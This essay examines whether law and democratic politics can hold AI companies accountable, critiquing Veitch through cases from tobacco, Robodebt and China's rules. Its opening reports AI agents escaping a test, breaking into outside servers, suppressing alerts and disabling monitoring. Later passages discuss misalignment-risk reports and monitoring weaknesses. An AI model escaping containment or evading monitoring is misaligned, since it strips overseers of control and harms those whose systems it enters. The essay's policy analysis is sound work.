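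OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes meet part of Kun's demand that accountability should alter the system, but OpenAI chose them and can reverse them unless a court orders it to keep them.

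They may not be enough, either. The September escape happened after the August pause. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Bovens requires only that an actor may face consequences. By that standard OpenAI is accountable to California, although the process is slow and unfinished. The case that Anthropic, Meta and Google are accountable is weaker, because Bonta has sued only OpenAI. OpenAI's complaint that it has been singled out is not much of a defence, but it is fair, since the other three have had to answer for little.

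### Unclassifiable or hard to prove?

Lawyers have called the break-ins unauthorised access, negligence, unfair competition and public nuisance. The disputes are about what OpenAI's staff knew, how careful they were and whether the company told the truth about its tests. A court can investigate all of these questions without deciding whether an AI agent can break the law.

Veitch's best evidence comes from criminal law, because it may turn out that no one committed a crime in the break-in. That is a serious gap, but it results from how legislatures have defined the offence. They could make it a crime to test dangerous agents recklessly, just as many countries punish reckless driving whether or not the driver meant to hit anyone.

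Detection may be harder to fix by legislation. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned from OpenAI whose agent it was. If the operator had never noticed the escape, or had noticed and kept quiet, Hugging Face might have had a good legal claim without knowing whom to sue.

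## Does law itself shield the builders and users of AI?

In the fourth step of his argument, Veitch says that legal systems have long authorised some people to harm others without answering for it, and he expects the builders and users of AI to benefit in the same way. If OpenAI escapes criminal liability for the Hugging Face break-in, most lawyers will blame a gap in the hacking statute, whereas Veitch would see an ordinary product of modern law.

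### Organised irresponsibility

This step draws on the idea of organised irresponsibility, a phrase the American sociologist C. Wright Mills was using by 1951. In *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, Galantino (2022) quotes Mills's contrast between older societies, where people could see who held power over them, and industrial societies, where they face remote organisations and cannot tell who is in charge. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck applied the idea to environmental dangers in the 1980s.

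The people involved may all have clear duties and perform them, yet cause harm that nobody answers for. Suppose forty factories each discharge a little waste into a river, within the limits of their permits. Scientists advised on the limits, officials set them, and the factories obeyed them, but the combined waste kills the fish. Beck, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, calls this "responsibility as impunity". Something similar could happen if an AI developer passed every required test, a hospital followed the purchasing rules, and a patient still died. Nguyen and colleagues add that people may blame the software because it behaves so much like a person.

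Beck thought that courts would struggle with such harm because they look for a single culprit. Galantino gives the example of the 2007 accident at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin, where complicated safety arrangements made it hard to trace the direct cause. The trial still exposed serious failings by individuals. But she argues that the investigators neglected the organisational causes because they concentrated on individuals.

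Veitch (2007) argues in *Law and Irresponsibility* that when lawmakers define what each person must answer for, they also define what nobody has to answer for, as the permits do for the river. One of the book's case studies is the United Nations (UN) embargo on Iraq from 1990 to 2003. Del Mar (2008), in *Jurisprudence on the Frontline*, reports Veitch's argument that the deaths the embargo caused came from actions rooted "firmly in legality". International law allowed the Security Council to impose sanctions, and Commonweal's *Sanctioning Death in Iraq* notes that there were no clear limits on the Council's powers. Two of the UN's humanitarian coordinators resigned, saying the UN had become complicit in genocide. In 1996, when a journalist asked the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, about the human toll, she replied that "we think the price is worth it", according to Times Higher Education's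 *Invisible War*.

Researchers disagree about how many people died. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a medical study, cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 child deaths from the 1991 war and the sanctions up to 1998, and another of at most 68,000 excess child deaths up to 1996. Demographers later found signs that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey behind the highest figures. Veitch's point holds even on the lower estimate, since nobody could make the Council answer for those deaths. But the embargo is a poor guide to how law treats companies, because no court had clear power to overrule the Council, whereas OpenAI has to appear before the courts of California.

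### Lawful and arbitrary at once

Veitch finds support in Friedrich Hayek, an economist best known for defending free markets. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that a government can violate the rule of law even when legislation authorises everything it does. If a statute let a minister deport anyone she disliked, each deportation would be lawful but arbitrary. Hayek's remedy was better laws that settle in advance how officials must act. He was writing about the state, and Veitch extends the point to private power.

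Veitch's main example is the old immunity of English husbands who raped their wives. He slightly overstates it when he says that they faced no legal accountability whatsoever, because courts could convict a husband of assault, and from 1949 they made an exception to the immunity for some couples whom a court had separated. But the immunity still shows that a legal system can permit terrible harm for centuries, even in a country that took pride in the rule of law.

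AI companies have no immunity as complete as that. A better parallel is hiring in the United States, where a private employer can generally reject an applicant for any reason except those the law specifically forbids, such as race, sex or age. Software that rejected everyone whose CV used a certain font would be absurd but might be legal. If most large employers bought the same software, an applicant could be shut out of an entire industry even though no one had violated her legal rights.

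### Can people contest law but not code?

The British barrister Jamie Susskind agrees with Veitch that digital technology creates unaccountable power. In *The Digital Republic*, he argues that programmers increasingly write the rules everyone else lives by. But Susskind thinks the purpose of law is to protect people from the powerful, and that it can do so even when the power comes from digital technology. He wants laws that reduce unaccountable power, keep government intrusion to a minimum, and make powerful technologies reflect the values of the people who live under them.

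Veitch replies that legal institutions have often helped to create unaccountable power, and that societies divided by wealth, race and gender have no common set of values for technology to reflect. The second objection is weak because divided societies can still set standards for technology. People who disagree about almost everything still want car brakes to work, and would presumably agree that hospital software shouldn't give patients ten times the right dose. They do disagree about what counts as fair hiring, but legislatures regularly pass laws on such questions without agreement.

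The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt offers a different reason to trust law more than code. McBride and Diver (2024) explain in *Research Study on Computational Law* that she traces the rule of law to writing and the printing press. Once laws were in print, people far from the lawmaker had to work out what the words meant. They disagreed, so someone had to hear their arguments and decide. A profession of lawyers grew up around this work, and governments eventually had to accept other people's interpretations of their own rules.

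Code can leave no room for this kind of argument. Suppose a lease allows a landlord to exclude a tenant who is "seriously" late with the rent. The tenant can argue that eight days is not serious, or that the landlord had agreed to wait. If the landlord fits a lock that automatically shuts her out on the eighth day, she will be excluded before she can make either argument.

Veitch answers that the foundations of law are also closed to argument, and that in this respect law works "exactly like code". A supreme court cannot question its own authority to decide legal questions without undermining itself. Veitch quotes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote that people who regulate their common life by law "are no longer free to choose the medium". The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu similarly observed that anyone who enters the legal field accepts that conflicts there "can only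 be resolved juridically".

He is right about the foundations, but most disputes are about rules that rest on them, and these are open to argument. The tenant cannot ask a judge to decide her case by tossing a coin, but she can argue that the lease did not allow the lock, and the judge can order the landlord to remove it. Law therefore gives her a way to contest the code. The passage from Habermas also says that people take part in making law, although only as legal subjects, whereas the tenant had no part in programming the lock.

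Bourdieu's point matters more for people whose real objection doesn't fit any legal claim. A parent who believes that nobody should sell artificial friends to children has to take that objection to a legislature. In court, she has to argue something narrower, as Megan Garcia did when she claimed that the app her son used was a defective product.

### How far the shields reach

Even if the foundations of law don't protect AI companies, particular rules might.

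**Trade secrecy** protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Veitch cites Nemitz's complaint that trade secret laws often protect technology companies from public review. The protection is weaker in court, where a judge can order a company to show its files in confidence to the other side's lawyers and experts. In the Houston case, the judge left the software company's secrets intact but let the teachers pursue their claim that the district could not fairly dismiss people using scores they could not check. Secrecy is a greater obstacle for people who are not in court, such as journalists, researchers and rejected job applicants. Zumbansen (2024), in *AI's Democratic Challenge*, adds that it can be harder to find out who really makes the decisions in a private company than in a public body.

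**Limited liability** means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. It doesn't protect the company itself, or an engineer who personally commits a wrong. Victims can go unpaid when a corporate group puts its risks in one company and its money in another. Suppose a developer sells its drug-stock agent through a subsidiary that has $10 million and no insurance. If the agent causes $500 million in losses, the victims will get at most 2% of what they are owed unless they can make the parent company pay.

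English courts have reached different results on whether a parent company is liable for harm connected to its subsidiaries. In 1990 the Court of Appeal refused to make the asbestos company Cape pay damages that American courts had awarded to injured workers. It accepted that a group may arrange its companies so that future liabilities fall on one rather than another. In 2012 the same court held Cape liable to a former employee of a subsidiary, because Cape had known more than the subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos and had taken some responsibility for the workers' health. An AI developer that controlled its subsidiary's safety testing might be liable on similar grounds.

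Contract terms can protect a company from liability to its own customers. In the 1990s, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. One was that software companies claimed to own their programs while using licences to disclaim liability for them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) finds that lawyers, managers and engineers have still not fully removed the four barriers.

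An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Federal law in the United States has required courts to enforce most such clauses since 1925, and in 2011 the Supreme Court allowed companies to combine them with a ban on class actions. Few people will pursue a $50 claim on their own. The hearings are usually private and create no precedent, so other victims learn little from them. In 2024 Disney tried to move a lawsuit over a woman's death after a restaurant meal into arbitration, partly on the grounds that her husband had once accepted the terms of a free trial of its streaming service. It backed down after a public outcry. European consumer law treats many of these clauses as unfair. The clauses also generally cannot bind people who never agreed to them, which usually includes a pedestrian hit by a driverless car.

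**Speech protection** limits American legislatures as well as people who sue. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. AI companies that use speech protection as a defence in lawsuits have had mixed results so far, and it is of little use to a company whose agents have broken into somebody's servers.

**Platform immunity** comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. This immunity has defeated many lawsuits over users' posts, and some over the software that recommends them. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which generates its own text.

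Relying on speech protection can also weaken a company's claim to platform immunity. A ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania died after TikTok's algorithm showed her videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. In 2024 a federal appeals court let her mother's lawsuit continue. The Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own speech, so the appeals judges reasoned that Section 230, which covers only other people's speech, did not protect TikTok's recommendations.

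The military exclusion in the European Union's AI Act protects governments and their suppliers. Veitch cites it as an example of lawmakers openly exempting harm from regulation. He leaves out that the exclusion covers only systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. If the police also use a surveillance system to catch burglars, the Act applies to that use.

National law, human rights law and the laws of war still apply to the excluded systems. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy, but the case reached the court only after Edward Snowden leaked secret documents about the surveillance. Governments can often withhold evidence on security grounds, and the family of a civilian killed abroad with the help of targeting software may never learn that software was involved.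 Of all these shields, the secrecy around military and intelligence work comes closest to what Veitch describes.

### Would control of AI mean giving up property?

Veitch considers the objection that the law on AI could change, as the law on marital rape did. He replies that this might be possible, but only by "jettisoning" elements of modern law that maintain the capitalist economy, including property, rights and individual legal personality. If this were true, the prospects for reform would be poor.

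His own example suggests otherwise. The House of Lords abolished the husband's immunity in 1991 by rejecting the old idea that a wife consented to sex once and for all when she married. The ruling gave married women fuller individual rights without requiring anyone to abandon rights or legal personality.

Liability rules also vary a great deal between market economies with private property. Times Higher Education's *Who is less responsible* compares what happens when a pedestrian runs out in front of a car. In London, the driver may owe nothing and might even recover the cost of repairs from the pedestrian. In Paris, the driver has to pay for the pedestrian's injuries even if the accident was unavoidable.

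The history of workplace injury is a harder test, because American judges once took a view rather like Veitch's. In the nineteenth century, injured workers in England and America often received nothing, because courts held that they had accepted the dangers of the job and that an employer was not liable when one worker carelessly injured another. In 1910 New York passed a law requiring employers in dangerous trades to compensate injured workers regardless of fault. The state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911, ruling that it took employers' property without due process. The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 people.

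New York's voters amended the state constitution in 1913, the legislature passed a new compensation law, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1917. Employers bought insurance and kept their factories. Workers generally lost the right to sue their employers for negligence in exchange for guaranteed but limited payments. Property rights had delayed the reform by a few years, but they did not have to be abolished for it to succeed.

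Reform took much longer for asbestos. Some manufacturers had evidence in the 1930s that the dust was harming workers, but American insulation workers did not win a leading case against them until 1973. By 2002 about 730,000 people had brought claims, which had cost companies and their insurers around $70 billion. The largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, sought bankruptcy protection in 1982. A trust took over the company's debts to victims and later cut payments to a tenth or less of what their claims were worth.

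American smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, and for about forty years the companies paid them almost nothing. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Litigation also forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, but it did not stop them from selling cigarettes.

These examples are strong evidence against Veitch's claim that control would require giving up property and legal personality. Liability depends on both, since a court can make a company pay only because the company is a legal person with assets. Veitch could reply that the payments merely put a price on suffering and left the same people in charge. He quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who wrote that a game whose rules permanently favour some players does not become fair because everyone obeys them. This criticism is reasonable for the tobacco settlement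 but less convincing for workplace injury, where having to pay for accidents gave employers a reason to prevent them.

The delays are more worrying for AI. Researchers had decades to study smokers and asbestos workers, whose exposure changed slowly, but AI companies may replace a model within months, before anyone has measured its harm. A very large accident could also do most of its damage before a court heard the first claim.

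Reform also depended on people with the power to overcome the industries' resistance. Workers had the vote, asbestos victims had lawyers who could bring thousands of claims, and the state governments that sued the tobacco companies had large medical bills to recover.

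## Can governments control AI companies?

In the fifth step of his argument, Veitch says that voters have no such power over AI companies. He calls the expectation that elections and parliaments will restrain AI a "democracy fallacy", modelling the phrase on the "transparency fallacy" that the technology lawyers Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale described in 2017. They warned that a right to see how an algorithm works does not necessarily bring justice or a remedy. Veitch thinks the same is true of the right to vote.

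### Voters and owners

Veitch takes the core of this step from the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi wrote that the American constitution cut people off "from power over their economic life" by giving private property the strongest protection imaginable. Americans had the vote but were still "powerless against owners". Veitch concludes that a democracy which fails to restrain economic power is working as its founders designed it to. He adds that large companies lawfully avoid tax on much of their profits, yet have more political influence than citizens who pay their taxes.

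Polanyi's description fits part of American history. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. But in 1926 it let towns keep factories out of residential areas, and in 1937 it upheld a minimum wage and largely stopped blocking economic legislation. Polanyi's point was already out of date in constitutional law when his book appeared. Property rights still make some measures expensive, because the government has to pay for property it takes outright, but they would not stop Congress from requiring AI developers to hold a licence. Speech protection would probably be a bigger obstacle.

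Polanyi's claim is more plausible as a description of politics. Voters may have the legal power to control AI companies but be unable to use it, because governments need the companies' information, money and technology.

### Obstacles to democratic regulation

*The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the Knight Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, describes these difficulties in more detail than Veitch does. Private companies do most of the innovation, and intellectual property law often keeps the results secret. Harm also tends to be visible only across many cases, so a single rejected job applicant can't tell whether the software is biased. There is also no agreement on how much error or imbalance is acceptable.

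According to the essay, AI has too many uses for any single regulator to supervise all of it. The work falls to courts, attorneys general, and state and local agencies, many of which lack expertise and money. They also face heavy lobbying, and fear of losing a technological race with China makes caution look unpatriotic.

The essay calls another set of obstacles "ontological", because they concern whether voters have preferences of their own for a government to follow. If AI systems shape what people believe and want, voters may come to approve of the companies they are supposed to restrain. The essay cites an estimate that targeted advertising may have changed 8 million votes in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. This estimate is hard to believe, since 8 million is nearly half of all the votes to leave.

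The Knight Institute essay treats this as the more manageable problem. A Facebook user who sees a conspiracy theory can still check another source, and governments and advertisers have always influenced people's preferences. This argument was easier to make before ChatGPT, since a chatbot that talks to someone for hours may influence them more than a news feed does. But chatbots have not persuaded Americans to support the industry, as their votes on data centres show.

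According to the essay, only a strong state can regulate AI, but such a state can also use AI against its own citizens. The danger is smaller where the law already restrains the government. Countries cannot choose when the technology arrives, however, so some may face it before they have those legal restraints.

The essay argues that democracies usually succeed by "muddling through", and it does not conclude that regulation will fail. It recommends making AI systems' effects public so that citizens can organise against the ones they dislike.

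### What outsiders can find out

Even companies that disclose a lot decide for themselves what to leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that much of this disclosure was voluntary. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but a review by Anthropic's own model is no substitute for an outside forum.

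The evaluation group METR read an internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was probably low. They thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

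Anthropic withheld from the public report some examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A member of Congress who read only the public report would therefore have got too favourable a picture. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review or cut parts of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

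METR had much better access for a second project, which assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about the speed-up from AI. Publicly, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up but put it below a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "roughly two" would have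 been more informative.

Faster research leaves governments less time to respond. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Congress and the courts can impose penalties, but they had less information than METR, which could question Anthropic but not penalise it. Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable, and a government inspector could deal with it by reading the evidence in confidence, as a judge can in a lawsuit.

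### What political money has bought

According to research cited in the Knight Institute essay, the technology industry was already one of the twenty biggest lobbying industries in the United States in 2017 and outspent commercial banks. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government, and OpenAI spent about $3 million.

Much larger sums now go into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules instead of differing state laws, and said it raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

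The money has had mixed results. In the Illinois congressional primaries of March 2026, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Even a win is weak evidence that the spending worked, because donors often choose candidates who were likely to win anyway.

Companies seem to have had more success weakening laws than stopping them. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The industry lobbied against it, and the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December lowered the maximum to $1 million. The law mainly affects developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, which take in $1 million in less than a day.

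The companies also disagree with each other. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in California's 2025 law on advanced AI and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Such disagreement doesn't fit Polanyi's picture of voters on one side and owners on the other. But legislators who rely on one AI company to defeat the others still depend on a company they are supposed to regulate.

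### Delay and pre-emption

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, had another year. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, but businesses had also campaigned for a delay. As a result, the duties will not protect a job applicant whom biased software rejects in the spring of 2027.

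But the same amendment also banned AI apps that create fake nude pictures of real people, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. European legislators could still act quickly against a widely understood harm, even as they postponed the more technical duties, which few voters would miss.

In the United States, the main dispute is over pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and California's AI law remains in force.

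Pre-emption can also come with new safeguards. A draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he did not find it clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

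The White House has preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the executives who met Trump that day.

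*Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the phrase "morally binding" from the announcement of the deal. Trump also called the accord "almost like a constitution" (*Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, The Jerusalem Post). Constitutions usually create courts or other bodies that can enforce them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

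By Bovens's definition, the accord does not make anyone accountable, because a company that breaks it does not have to explain itself to any forum. The accord might still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice if the promise was specific enough to break.

The accord didn't bind anyone else either. A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on the day the companies signed it, and California's attorney general served his subpoena the next day. In a federal system, companies that satisfy the president may still have to deal with state governments.

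### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Veitch expects societies to become so dependent on AI that governments will rescue AI companies, as they rescued banks in 2008. The American military already relies on AI, and in 2026 it had a dispute with one of its AI suppliers.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously kept for foreign suppliers, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. He gave the Pentagon six months, which suggests that it could not easily manage without the software. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, so the government seems to depend on the industry more than on any one company.

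Two courts ruled differently on parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

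The dispute is strong evidence that a government can hurt an AI company when it wants to. But the government was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit what the government could do, not holding the company to account for harm. The Knight Institute essay describes this danger of a strong state. The appeals court's reasoning is also awkward for anyone who wants developers to answer for their models, because a developer with no influence over its models could not correct them.

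### Powers that governments have used

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun investigating AI companies under existing law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for effects on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

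This is much closer to accountability than the White House accord because the companies have to answer, but the consequences are less certain. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order first and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Trump also dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, so whether it pursues a company may depend on that company's relationship with the White House.

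California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced AI models, although the White House and much of the industry opposed state regulation. That opposition can fail even when Trump's party controls Congress, as the Senate's 99–1 vote showed.

The most direct evidence against Polanyi comes from local elections. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on restricting data centres and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These voters had power over owners, since they limited what some of the world's richest companies could build on private land.

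But opponents of the data centres mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The power to refuse a building does not give a town any say in how the models inside it behave, and the company can often build in another county. If enough places followed, the votes could restrain AI companies by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, but they would not make anyone explain why an agent broke into Hugging Face.

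### A law with little visible compliance

Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that companies will obey it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues tested the law in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which means they could find an audit for fewer than one employer in twenty.

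The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. But an employer that finds bias might decide that publishing the audit is riskier than ignoring the law. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders could not tell whether an employer was exempt or disobeying the law.

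The city did little to check whether companies were complying with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's enforcement. The responsible city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

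The city relies on complaints from applicants to enforce the law, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them. It could fix much of this by extending the law to every tool that ranks applicants and inspecting employers without waiting for a complaint. The law's failure is better evidence of poor drafting and weak enforcement than of an inherent flaw in democracy. Still, legislators who want credit for acting on AI may have little reason to fund inspectors.

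### Does China do better?

Veitch argues that authoritarian states will also fail to control AI companies. China is the obvious test because it has detailed AI rules, a powerful regulator, and no opposition party or independent press to obstruct the government.

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules also hold the provider responsible, as the producer, for the content its system generates. China can therefore punish a company for a chatbot's output without deciding whether the chatbot itself broke the law.

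A technical standard from 2024 sets out how companies should test their models. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the types of content the authorities forbid, which range from subversion to discrimination. Testers draw 1,000 of these questions, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The last requirement stops a company from passing by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

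About 300 services had completed the filing process by the end of 2024. The regulator can order a company to correct or suspend its service, and it runs enforcement campaigns. It reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing 960,000 pieces of content in the first stage of one 2025 campaign. These self-reported figures measure activity more than results.

The courts have been more lenient. A man sued a Chinese AI company after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a university and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in a decision that became public in January 2026. It held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise, and that the company was liable only if it had been at fault. In Canada, Jake Moffatt won a claim against Air Canada over wrong information from its chatbot.

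In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains why Chinese regulation can be harsh one year and lax the next. In her account, officials let technology companies grow until the top leadership signals its displeasure. Agencies then compete to show their zeal and go too far. In November 2020 regulators halted the share offering of the financial technology company Ant Group, and in 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. When the economy suffered, the leadership began to encourage the companies again.

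In separate work on AI, Zhang argues that China's rules are more lenient than they look, because the government also wants its companies to succeed. The first draft of the 2023 rules covered both the development and use of models. The final version exempts organisations that do not offer their systems to the public, so it would not apply to a test like the one that OpenAI's agents escaped from. China's general cybersecurity law might still apply to such a test. Zhang warns that this leniency could delay regulation until after a serious accident.

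Veitch's fourth reason for expecting authoritarian states to fail is similar. He thinks that governments that rely on economic growth for their legitimacy cannot risk holding back a technology that promises more of it. Zhang's account supports this fairly well. But the US government and the European Union face the same pressure, so it doesn't show that authoritarian states have a special weakness. Veitch adds that AI will leave such regimes with many redundant and disaffected workers, which may be true but concerns their stability more than their control over AI.

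Veitch also says that even the harshest police cannot threaten an AI agent, and that an agent cannot feel loyalty to the Party. Neither reason matters much while the state can punish the operator. The police can threaten an executive whose chatbot insults the leadership, and the regulator cares about what the chatbot writes, not whether it is loyal. Both reasons would matter more for an agent that had escaped its operator's control.

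His remaining reason, that software crosses borders easily, is the strongest. OpenAI's agents reached Australian government websites from an American company's test, and authoritarian rule would not have kept them out. China also has trouble controlling its own models once they are abroad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. Within a month, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to discuss subjects that Beijing censors.

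China has shown that a determined state can make AI companies within its borders obey it. But this control mainly serves the government. The regulator can demand an explanation from a company whose chatbot mentions the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but citizens have no independent court or free election through which to challenge that censorship.

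## Have governments answered for harm done by their own automated systems?

People harmed by a democratic government's own automated systems can go to independent courts and can vote the government out. Welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands have gone on long enough to show what these remedies achieve. The Australian system did simple arithmetic, and the Dutch authorities combined a harsh rule with a statistical risk score, so neither case involved anything like today's AI models.

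### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and compared each fortnight's figure with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The system would assume she had earned A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. If she couldn't explain the difference, the department would declare that she owed it money, which it could take from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

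Australia's government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to the judge in a class action over it (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The government collected about A$751 million of this.

Officials had known of the legal problem from the start. In late 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might conflict with the legislation, which required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials briefed Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary.

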